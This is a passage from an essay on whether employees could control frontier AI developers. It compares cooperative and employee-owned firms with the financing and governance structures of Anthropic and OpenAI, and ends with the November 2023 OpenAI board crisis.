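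If employee-controlled firms do well once they exist, why do people so seldom create them? Dow's main answer is that workers can't tell a good business idea from a bad one, so they won't pay much to join a new firm, and a founder with a good idea earns more by keeping control. Employees thinking of buying an existing company also struggle to judge its prospects, because they can't trust the owners' account and no individual gains much by investigating. A founder who gave control away, as John Spedan Lewis did, would avoid both problems.

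This evidence is encouraging for industries that have both worker-controlled and conventional firms. It can't show how a worker-controlled firm would do in an industry that has none, and AI development needs far more capital than the firms in these studies did.

### Mondragon's savings and the failure of Fagor

Mondragon's cooperatives raise much of their capital by keeping their profits. Freundlich, Lezeta Ruiz de Alegría and colleagues explain in *The Mondragon Corporation and its Member Company Soraluce* that on average a cooperative puts 50% of its profit after tax into collective reserves and gives 10% to non-profit organisations. The other 40% goes into accounts in the members' names, which pay interest in profitable years. Members receive the balance only when they leave or retire.

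These accounts reduce the horizon problem because members eventually get that money back. They never get back the half that goes into reserves, so the theory predicts that they would keep reserves small. Basque law requires them to put only 20% into reserves, but Mondragon's cooperatives save well over twice that. This suggests that people who expect to spend their careers at a firm, in a town where their children may work too, look further ahead than the theory assumes, though researchers who change employers every few years might not.

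The cooperatives also pool money. Their bank, founded in 1959, lent local savings to new cooperatives. A solidarity fund helps cooperatives in trouble. If a cooperative has no work for some of its members, the group pays them 80% of their wages until it finds them another job.

In 2013 this system failed to save Fagor Electrodomésticos, a home appliance maker that was Mondragon's original cooperative and its largest industrial one. Fagor had bought the French manufacturer Brandt in 2005 and was heavily in debt when the Spanish housing boom ended. Mondragon had already supported Fagor but refused to provide more money, and Fagor filed for bankruptcy that October.

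Freundlich and colleagues, most of whom work at Mondragon's own university, blame Fagor's failure mainly on the collapse of the Spanish appliance market. They also mention a mistaken strategy and members who had lost interest in the firm. An investor-owned company might well have failed in the same conditions. But under worker ownership the loss fell on the members, whose accounts were part of Fagor's capital and were wiped out when it failed. Mondragon found other jobs or arranged early retirement for most of them.

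A cooperative group's shared fund can rescue a small member more easily than the group's largest one. An employee-controlled AI developer would be in a worse position than Fagor because it would have no group to support it.

Eroski, Mondragon's supermarket chain, grew faster than its members' savings and paid for much of the expansion with debt. Its workforce rose from 6,900 in 1991 to about 45,000 in 2007, and most of the new staff were employees but not members. In 2009 more than 70% of the members' representatives approved a plan to extend cooperative ownership to its operations across Spain, but the recession interrupted it. Eroski spent the next several years selling assets and renegotiating its debt.

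Economists call the return of a worker-controlled firm to investor or managerial control *degeneration*. Eroski partly degenerated because the share of its workforce with a vote shrank, even though no investor took over.

John Lewis considered outside investors but decided to pay for its investments itself. It also did not try borrowing heavily or expanding through non-members. A retailer that is short of cash can refurbish its shops more slowly, but an AI developer that waited two years to save up for chips would probably no longer be at the frontier.

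### How SAIC and Goldman Sachs gave up control

Skilled people were the main asset of Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which did research and engineering for the American government. The physicist J. Robert Beyster founded it in 1969 and sold shares widely to the staff. By 2004 it had more than 43,000 employees and was the second-largest employee-owned company in the United States, according to Xconomy's *SAIC Founder J. Robert Beyster Dies* (2014).

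SAIC needed cash even though it didn't have to build factories, because employees who left or retired wanted to sell their shares and the company's internal market had too few buyers. According to its *Final Prospectus Filed Pursuant to Rule 424(b)(3)* (2006), SAIC spent more than $2.4 billion over five years buying shares back. It considered raising private equity, borrowing more and persuading employees to buy more shares, but decided that a stock market listing would work best.

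The listing in October 2006 raised about $1.1 billion from the public. SAIC's *Final Prospectus* puts the special dividend to existing shareholders at $2.45 billion, more than twice what the listing raised. About 35,000 people shared the dividend, an average of around $70,000 each.

Existing holders also received shares with ten votes each. *SAIC (B)* (Hall and Lee, 2011) reports that the public owned 20% of the company after the listing and therefore had only about 2.4% of the votes. This should have kept investors from taking control for many years.

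The arrangement lasted less than three years. According to *Special Employee Voting Rights End at SAIC*, a note from NCEO, an American research group on employee ownership, SAIC's board concluded that the ten-vote shares were putting off investors, as the share price had barely moved since the listing. In June 2009 shareholders voted to convert them into ordinary shares. Beyster (2009), in *SAIC's Employee-Ownership Continues to Shift; Blasi Speaks*, relays a report that 85% took part and two-thirds of those voted in favour. Current and former employees still had most of the votes, so the change needed support from at least some of them, and it left employees with a minority of the votes.

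The board's reasoning was weak, because American shares as a whole had fallen by about a third since SAIC's listing, which made a flat price a fairly good result. But employees who owned shares stood to gain from anything that might raise the price, and each had little to lose from having slightly less say in the company.

Managers had gained power before any outside investor arrived. Beyster's successor, Kenneth Dahlberg, came from the defence contractor General Dynamics in 2003 and reorganised SAIC as a conventional hierarchy. In 2005 the company stopped publicly calling itself "An Employee-Owned Company". Beyster later accepted that he had failed to create mechanisms to preserve employee ownership, according to Washington Technology's *Beyster outlines what went wrong with SAIC's employee-ownership model* (2014). NCEO says that at most other majority employee-owned companies that went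 public, leaders also promised to keep the culture and the employees' stake, but both dwindled.

Until 1999, the investment bank Goldman Sachs was a partnership owned by about 220 of its roughly 13,000 staff. The partners' money was the bank's capital, and they could withdraw it over time after retiring. When trading went badly in 1994, dozens of partners left, and those who stayed had to worry about losing the departing partners' capital.

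Goldman's partnership found outside investors willing to invest without voting rights. In 1986 the Japanese bank Sumitomo paid $500 million for 12.5% of the profits, with no say in management. But in the late 1990s Goldman's leaders wanted capital that nobody could withdraw and shares they could use to buy other companies.

The partners also had a strong personal reason to list. Earlier generations had left with roughly the book value of their stakes, while those who were partners in 1999 could sell at the market price, which was several times higher. They kept a gain that would otherwise have passed from one generation of partners to the next. After the listing, they agreed to vote their shares as a bloc, but the bloc shrank as they sold.

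In both firms, the people with control could make a lot of money by giving it up. The temptation would be far stronger at an AI developer, where share prices have risen much faster. Employees face it whenever their votes are attached to shares they can sell, or when they can vote to abolish their own rights in exchange for a higher price.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have to pay

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much frontier AI costs. The company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and had agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing capacity over the next seven to ten years. It owes most of that whether or not it uses the capacity.

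Anthropic raised about $105 billion more in its November 2026 IPO. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives a higher total, more than $107 billion, because it includes shares the founders sold for themselves.

OpenAI is a private company, so its figures come from documents that reporters have seen and are less certain than a public company's. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, found a loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025 in the company's audited accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a loss of $21 billion, which matches the difference between revenue and spending, so the larger figure presumably includes accounting charges.

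Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* reports OpenAI's quarterly results for 2026, and Sostav's *OpenAI привлекла первые $11 млрд* covers its funding rounds. Mint reports an estimate of about $750 billion for the company's computing costs through 2030, while Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) cites a higher figure from an investor presentation.

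| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funding of 2026 | About $105 billion, in November | $122 billion, in March |
| Recent operating loss | $0.7 billion, first half of 2026 | $10.9 billion, third quarter of 2026 |
| Future computing | More than $475 billion, already agreed | $750 billion to $856 billion, projected |

No worker-owned firm has come close to financing anything on this scale. Mondragon, with 70,000 workers, sold €10.6 billion of goods and services in all of 2022, while Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 alone. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees had supplied the money it raised in November, each would have had to contribute almost $20 million.

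A developer might eventually cover its own costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. But $475 billion over seven to ten years is $48 billion to $68 billion a year, far more than Anthropic's operating profit. OpenAI is further from covering its costs. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

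These fixed payments would threaten employee control even if employees held every vote. Dario Amodei has said that a company could go bankrupt if it buys computing capacity for growth that arrives a year late. In a bankruptcy, creditors and a court decide what happens to the firm, regardless of its charter.

Still, some of the financing already resembles labour hiring capital. In one type of deal, a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion. The lenders rely on the chips and Broadcom's guarantee, so they don't need votes at Anthropic. An employee-controlled developer could in principle rent chips this way too, but Broadcom would probably hesitate to guarantee the debt if the developer had no shareholders' money to absorb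 losses first.

### Investors who accept shares without votes

The most plausible way for employees to control a frontier developer is for the firm to sell investors economic rights and give employees the votes. Investors have often bought shares with little or no voting power, although Dow's theory predicts that they would be reluctant to buy into such a firm. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, raised $3.4 billion in 2017 by selling non-voting shares to the public. Alphabet's non-voting shares usually trade close to the price of its voting shares.

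Anthropic sold $26 billion of its shares to seven companies, which received no votes. The buyers, listed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They paid the same price as the public, who got one vote per share.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. An ordinary vote at Anthropic carries very little power, because the founders and the trust choose the directors between them. The seven buyers also supply chips or computing to AI developers, so they had other reasons to invest. According to Anthropic's filing, their shares generally gain a vote if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

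Investors may be less willing to leave the votes to employees than to founders. Investors in Snap and Anthropic trusted particular founders, who owned a large stake and would lose a fortune if the company did badly. Employees with votes and few shares could profit at investors' expense. If they held all the votes and 5% of the shares, they could vote themselves $1 billion in extra pay and lose only $50 million as shareholders, while the other shareholders lost $950 million. Investors who expected this would offer much less for shares, or refuse to buy any.

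Giving employees more shares would reduce this temptation but, as the Harvard chapter argued, would also give them less reason to vote for caution.

It would be better to limit what employees vote on. They could elect some of the directors and veto the release of dangerous models, while directors chosen by investors set everyone's pay. Investors would not have to worry that employees would vote themselves the company's money, but they would risk some delayed products. They already accept that risk at Anthropic, whose prospectus warns that the company may put its public purpose ahead of profit.

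The histories of SAIC and Goldman Sachs also suggest how to stop employees from giving up their control. Each employee could have one vote, which they could not sell and would lose on leaving. Employees who sold their shares would keep their votes, and new employees would not have to buy a membership. Trustees with no financial stake would have to consent to abolishing the votes, since employees might otherwise agree to it for a higher share price, as many of SAIC's shareholders apparently did.

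No frontier developer has tried employee control, so nobody knows how much less investors would pay for shares in one that did. Anthropic has a class of shares for employees, but those shares carry votes on so few matters that the success of the company's listing is little evidence of how investors would value a firm whose employees had more control.

Investors without votes can still attach conditions to new money, as OpenAI's investors did to remove its profit cap. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year would face such demands repeatedly, and employees who wanted their wages and share grants to continue might well give in.

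A company would therefore do best to give employees strong voting rights when investors are competing to invest, and to raise enough money then to last for years. Anthropic was in that position in November 2026, when its shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the offering price. By contrast, OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion that autumn at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to $20 billion and had secured $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

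## How the controls at Anthropic and OpenAI work, and whether they hold

Investors wanted Anthropic's shares so much in November 2026 that they accepted almost no say in the company. OpenAI had settled its structure a year earlier, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Each company has a body that is meant to protect its mission and that chooses most or all of its directors. Such a body can keep investors from taking over and still leave the chief executive as free as before, so it makes sense to judge its effect on each separately.

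### Anthropic's five classes of share

The table combines the description in Anthropic's prospectus with further terms from Lichtenberg and Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, including three of the seven directors; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of this vote | Yes | Nothing |
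| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | The same matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No | Too few founders remain, or Founder LLC dissolves |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of the other four directors | No | No expiry date |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No | The end of Class F |
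| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. Together they own more than a quarter of the company, but their Class N shares do not let them vote on its directors. This protects Anthropic from two suppliers that might want it to put their business first, one of which, Google, is also a rival developer.

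Class N also removes the shareholders best placed to challenge an executive. An investor with a seventh of the shares has far more to gain from investigating how Anthropic's leaders behave than one with a thousandth. Class N therefore restrains investors and, if anything, leaves executives less constrained. Suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that there is no evidence of a supplier using its rights under these contracts to pressure the company.

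### How four founders can direct the Class F share

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. If holders of Class A have *A* votes between them, the single Class F share has:

*F* = *A* × 0.501 / 0.499 ≈ 1.004*A*

With 10 billion Class A shares outstanding, Founder LLC casts about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 5 billion, Founder LLC would cast about 15.06 billion votes and keep its majority.

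Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides, so any four of them control the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each founder owns about 1.5% of the company, so four founders with about 6% of the stock can outvote all the other shareholders, including the other three founders.

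This restrains Dario Amodei more than Meta's shares restrain Mark Zuckerberg, who needs nobody's agreement. Amodei has to persuade three of the other six founders, although one of the six is his sister, and any four of them could outvote him. But the founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, and most of them work under him. The general vote also elects only three directors, so the other founders could not replace the board that employs him even if they turned against him. The Class F share leaves outside investors with almost no influence. The prospectus warns holders of Class A that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

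If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share generally copies the split among the Class A votes, subject to a quorum. If 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal, for example, Founder LLC divides its own votes 60 to 40, so the total is the same as if the Class F share did not exist. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, but they can fail to reach the required majority if someone abstains, if a departure leaves an even number, or if the matter is one that Libnanews says needs more than a bare majority. The founders therefore have a good reason to settle disagreements privately, since they otherwise risk leaving the decision to Class A shareholders.

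As founders leave, the number of people needed to control the company falls, from three of five members to two of three. The arrangement starts to end only when there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days later, about a year and a half after the number fell below three. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that founders must also keep a minimum number of shares to count.

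After that, the Class A holders alone will elect the three ordinary directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. An outside investor who won every contest would need about three years to fill all three seats, and the trust would still have chosen the other four directors.

### What employees decide with Class E

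Class E is the only formal voting right that Anthropic gives employees for being employees, and the cover of the prospectus describes it in a single vague phrase. Before the filing, Business Standard described the employees' votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

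If he is right, employees help decide whether the trust keeps its power, which may be the most important decision under Anthropic's charter. That is still far less than employee control, because none of these accounts describes a staff vote on the chief executive, ordinary directors or the release of a model. The elected employee director proposed in the Brookings essay would give staff more regular influence, and Ferreras's second chamber would give them far more.

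An employee vote on the trust's powers could help either the trust or the founders. For example, the trust might elect directors who dismiss Dario Amodei, and the other founders might respond by trying to take away its powers. If the founders need the employees' agreement, the employees could protect the trust by refusing, in which case Class E restrains the founders, or help defeat it by agreeing, in which case Class E restrains the trust. The wording of Class E cannot determine which they will choose.

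Tying these votes to employees' charitable pledges selects voters with less money at stake, which partly addresses the worry that employees with large shareholdings will vote for whatever raises the share price. But it also gives the most votes to people who had many shares to pledge. These are mostly early and senior staff, who probably know the founders best and trust them most. Staff who have pledged nothing presumably have little or no vote.

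The Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, so employees will lose their say over the trust just as the founders' departure makes it the strongest body in the company.

### The trust's four seats

According to Zinner, one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, which makes the trust's majority less secure. The trust can freely fill only three seats, the same number as the general shareholder vote fills. If the fourth seat stayed empty for lack of approval, each side would have three directors, and a motion to dismiss the chief executive would fail on a tie.

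The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, and Anthropic says they make the selection in consultation with the company. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so she can hear about new trustees before they are appointed. Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors there, but she can serve because Nasdaq exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of most directors, as the trust does at Anthropic.

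The notice requirement is a weakness but not a fatal flaw, because it doesn't include a veto. The one-year terms are a larger weakness, because a trustee who wants to confront the company needs colleagues who will support renewal a few months later. Ben Bernanke, who became a trustee in June 2026, had much more security as a governor of the Federal Reserve, where terms last 14 years.

The other trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Shah is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined in January 2026 but was no longer a trustee by October.

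This turnover matters because trustees have to judge a company whose executives know it far better than they do. Two of the original trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, were experts on the dangers of AI. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post with updates from 2024, complains that both had left without being replaced and that Anthropic had been slow to announce it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks focused on good governance in general rather than AI safety. Without experts on AI safety, the trustees will depend more on Anthropic's own staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

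The trust was slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. Under an earlier charter, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. Its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

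Finding directors whom everyone trusts and who have no conflicts of interest takes time, but the trust went about 17 months without the board majority it was entitled to, while Anthropic grew into one of the most valuable companies in the world.

The trust's known record consists mostly of these appointments. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. Narasimhan now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They are experienced and have their own careers, so they depend on Amodei less than insiders would. Most come from big business, and none made a career in AI safety.

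The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director, blocked a release or made the company give up money. No trustee is known to have publicly objected in February 2026 when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The trustees may have changed decisions in private, since their role includes advising the board and its leaders, but outsiders cannot tell whether the trust is quietly effective or goes along with management.

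After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not. That assurance was more plausible when the trust's appointees were a minority of the board. Four directors chosen by the trust could now dismiss Amodei at one meeting, and investors could do very little about it. The trust can formally restrain both investors and executives, but so far it has affected only the investors.

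### Who can change the trust

From the beginning, Anthropic's founders and lawyers wanted a safeguard in case the trust went wrong. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers call it "a kind of modest experiment" and describe a failsafe that lets a large majority of shareholders override the trustees. The required majority would rise over time because Anthropic's commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful.

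AI Lab Watch found that, under the charter in force before the listing, changing the provisions on the trust required the consent of at least 75% of the directors as well as a shareholder vote. On a board of seven that means six directors, so any two could have blocked a change. Such a rule protects the trust better than most shareholder thresholds could, because the trust itself elects four directors. But those directors would have to be willing to defend the trust, and they owe their duties to the company.

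Before the listing, the Financial Times reported that shareholders with 85% of the votes could change the trust. Who can block a vote at that threshold depends on which shares count:

- If the Class F share counts, nobody can reach 85% without the founders' 50.1%. Other shareholders could also block a change with slightly more than 30% of Class A, which would carry 15% of the total vote.
- If only Class A counts, a blocking group needs just over 15% of that class. The founders' holdings in Financial Express add up to 1.7 billion shares, or about a tenth of the company. Class A makes up at most two-thirds of the company, because Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold Class N. The founders therefore have roughly 15% of Class A, and could probably block a change with a little help from their staff.

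Under either method, outside investors could not change the trust against the founders' wishes. The large holdings of Class N shares weaken these investors' position further. Israel said in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's shares would not count towards the supermajority.

The founders are a greater threat to the trust than investors are. Investors may be unable to abolish the trust, but if Mowshowitz reads the final terms correctly, the executives it supervises could overrule or abolish it together with the employees they hired. The executives would need the support of Class E holders, and the prospect of a lot of bad publicity might well deter them for as long as Anthropic's reputation for caution helps it sell its products and recruit staff.

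Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. Even if someone with no commitment to public benefit got hold of it, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions mostly help directors resist investors. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that a public benefit corporation need not seek the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The law requires the company to report on its progress towards its purpose at least every two years, but does not require an independent audit.

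### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than its counterpart at Anthropic. It has the right to choose every director of the business, with no seats reserved for shareholders' representatives, and that right does not shrink when the company sells stock.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work but no longer control the business. In May 2025, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, after objections from former employees and civic groups and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general had a say because the nonprofit was a charity, and under American law an attorney general can go to court if a charity's directors give away its assets or abandon its purpose.

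When the restructuring went ahead that October, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California obtained several conditions:

1. On safety and security questions, directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' interests.
2. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and it can demand extra precautions or stop a release.
3. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the business's board, whose meetings the chair may attend as an observer.
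4. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who did not also direct the business.
5. OpenAI has to notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's charter, which tells directors to balance safety against shareholders' interests. An OpenAI director who approved a dangerous release because a funding round depended on it would break the company's own rules. But almost any decision about a model has commercial reasons too, and a director can usually find a sincere argument that the mission requires moving fast.

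The other conditions are meant to separate the Foundation from the business it oversees, but they are weak. When the new structure began, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee.

Because seven people sit on both boards, the Foundation's right to dismiss the business's board is close to a right of those seven to dismiss themselves. The conditions require only two directors who do not sit on both boards, and on a board of eight those two could raise an alarm but could not outvote the other six. The board can still dismiss Altman, as any board could, but OpenAI has no second group that would notice if the board had grown too close to him.

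The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI's success. Later funding rounds have presumably reduced its original share of about 26%, but even a fifth of OpenAI would be worth $250 billion at its autumn 2026 valuation. If a long delay to a product cut the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose $25 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Its directors could honestly conclude that the charity's work justified the risk of releasing the product without the delay. Anthropic's trustees don't have this reason to hesitate before delaying a product.

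The safety committee is probably OpenAI's most useful restraint on executives, because it can stop one product without dismissing anybody. However, three of its four members sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever stopped a release. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had stopped or changed one, citing confidentiality.

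OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model in late September 2026 because of security concerns, CNA reported. This is good evidence that the company can cancel a launch at a late stage. It is weaker evidence that the committee can stop a launch that Altman wants, because CNA attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the committee.

Investors got the profit cap removed, but only the attorneys general obtained terms in these negotiations that both the investors and the executives opposed. They could do this without shares or board seats because OpenAI could not safely complete the restructuring while they objected.

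### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Guardians elsewhere have had much longer to come into conflict with owners. The table compares five of them.

| Guardian | Directors it can choose | Its stake in the company | Who can overrule or discipline it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of seven, one of them with a further approval | None | The founders together with employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |
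| OpenAI Foundation | All | About 26% in October 2025 | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, through the courts |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Most of its own members, but none of the owner's directors | None | In practice, the owner |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | All those whom shareholders elect, with about 77% of the votes | About 28% | Denmark's regulator of foundations |
| Hershey's charitable trust | Most, with about 77% of the votes in 2002 | About 31% in 2002 | Pennsylvania's attorney general, through the courts |

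When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract gave the company a board that Unilever did not control. The board was responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and for protecting its brand. Unilever took charge of finance and operations and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

The arrangement broke down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states sold Unilever securities in protest. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream there. The independent board sued, a federal judge refused to block the deal, and the two sides settled that December. The board had a contractual right to protect the mission, but Unilever owned the business and could sell it before a court ruled on what that right meant.

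Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of suppressing Ben & Jerry's statements about the war in Gaza. A few months later it alleged that Unilever had decided to remove Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because he supported the social mission, and had not consulted the board properly. Unilever denied breaking the agreement, and Stever left.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum declared that the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer fit to serve, which she disputed. Although Magnum could not choose the board's members, it also introduced a nine-year limit on membership, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible.

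This guardian had little chance of restraining an executive because it could not hire or dismiss one. In Stever's case, it tried to protect a chief executive from the owner. Guardians and executives often side with each other against investors, and a structure that weakens investors can strengthen a chief executive even if nobody intends that.

Anthropic's trust is in a much better position because it elects directors of the company itself rather than of a subsidiary. No parent company can sell Anthropic's business without its board's consent. But, as with the term limits at Ben & Jerry's, rules that seem purely administrative could decide a dispute before anyone votes on whether to keep the trust. These include the rules on who may be a trustee and who approves the fourth director.

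### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

Foundations that hold most of a company's votes can act much more forcefully. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug maker through shares with extra votes. In May 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half in a year, the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had pressed for a change and joined the board as an observer.

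The foundation then disagreed with the rest of the board about how many directors to replace. That October the company's chair and six other directors said they would step down, and in November the foundation used its votes to make Sørensen chair of the company too. Within about six months, the foundation had removed the chief executive and most of the shareholder-elected directors.

Novo Nordisk's guardian restrains both investors and executives, since no other investor can take over the company and its executives can lose their jobs. It acted, however, because the company was losing sales to an American rival. A guardian with a large stake has strong reasons to dismiss a chief executive who loses money but much weaker reasons to dismiss one who makes money dangerously, which is the case that matters at OpenAI.

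Sørensen had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, so he knew the business well enough to challenge its managers. Trustees with careers in public policy may struggle to do the same at an AI developer. But Sørensen's position also meant that one former executive now led both the company and the foundation that controls it.

A state attorney general and a court can stop a guardian that makes a questionable decision, as they did at the chocolate maker Hershey. A charitable trust that supports a school for poor children has long held most of the company's votes. In 2002 its trustees decided to sell Hershey because more than half of the trust's wealth was in the company's stock, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Workers, residents and former pupils protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, persuaded the court that supervises charities to halt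 the sale. The trustees then abandoned it, and most of them soon lost their positions.

Fisher was running for governor at the time, and it isn't clear that he helped the children. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in 2008 that stopping the sale had cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, much of it borne by the trust. A public official who can enforce a guardian's duties can also respond to voters who want something else, such as keeping a factory in their town.

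In 2007, Hershey's trust used its votes to replace most of the company's directors because of poor results. The Novo Nordisk Foundation also used its votes against its company's leadership over commercial performance.

Pennsylvania could intervene at Hershey, and Delaware and California could intervene at OpenAI, because a charity oversees each company. Under Anthropic's trust agreement, the company and the founders' vehicle have enforcement rights, but no public official does. If the trustees stopped doing their job, the people with the clearest right to complain would therefore include the executives they are supposed to restrain.

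## What employees of AI developers have done with their power

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the board to reinstate the chief executive it had just dismissed, even though they had no votes and no seat on the board. Nobody else has overruled the board of a frontier AI developer so completely. Most other protests by AI developers' staff have asked executives for more caution, and most of those have failed.

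### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Three worked at the company: Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board.

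They told the public little beyond their complaint about Altman's candour. More came out in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman and Brockman. Musk accused the two of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. McCauley testified that the directors had worried about Altman's resistance to oversight, about lies and about complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman answered that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

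A law firm hired by OpenAI's next board concluded in March 2024 that the previous directors had dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about the safety of a product. So the staff were deciding whether directors could remove a chief executive they distrusted.

The reversal took five days:

- On Friday the board made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman quit, and so did three senior researchers.
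- On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them.
- On Monday about 500 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 staff had signed, including Sutskever.
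- Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board.

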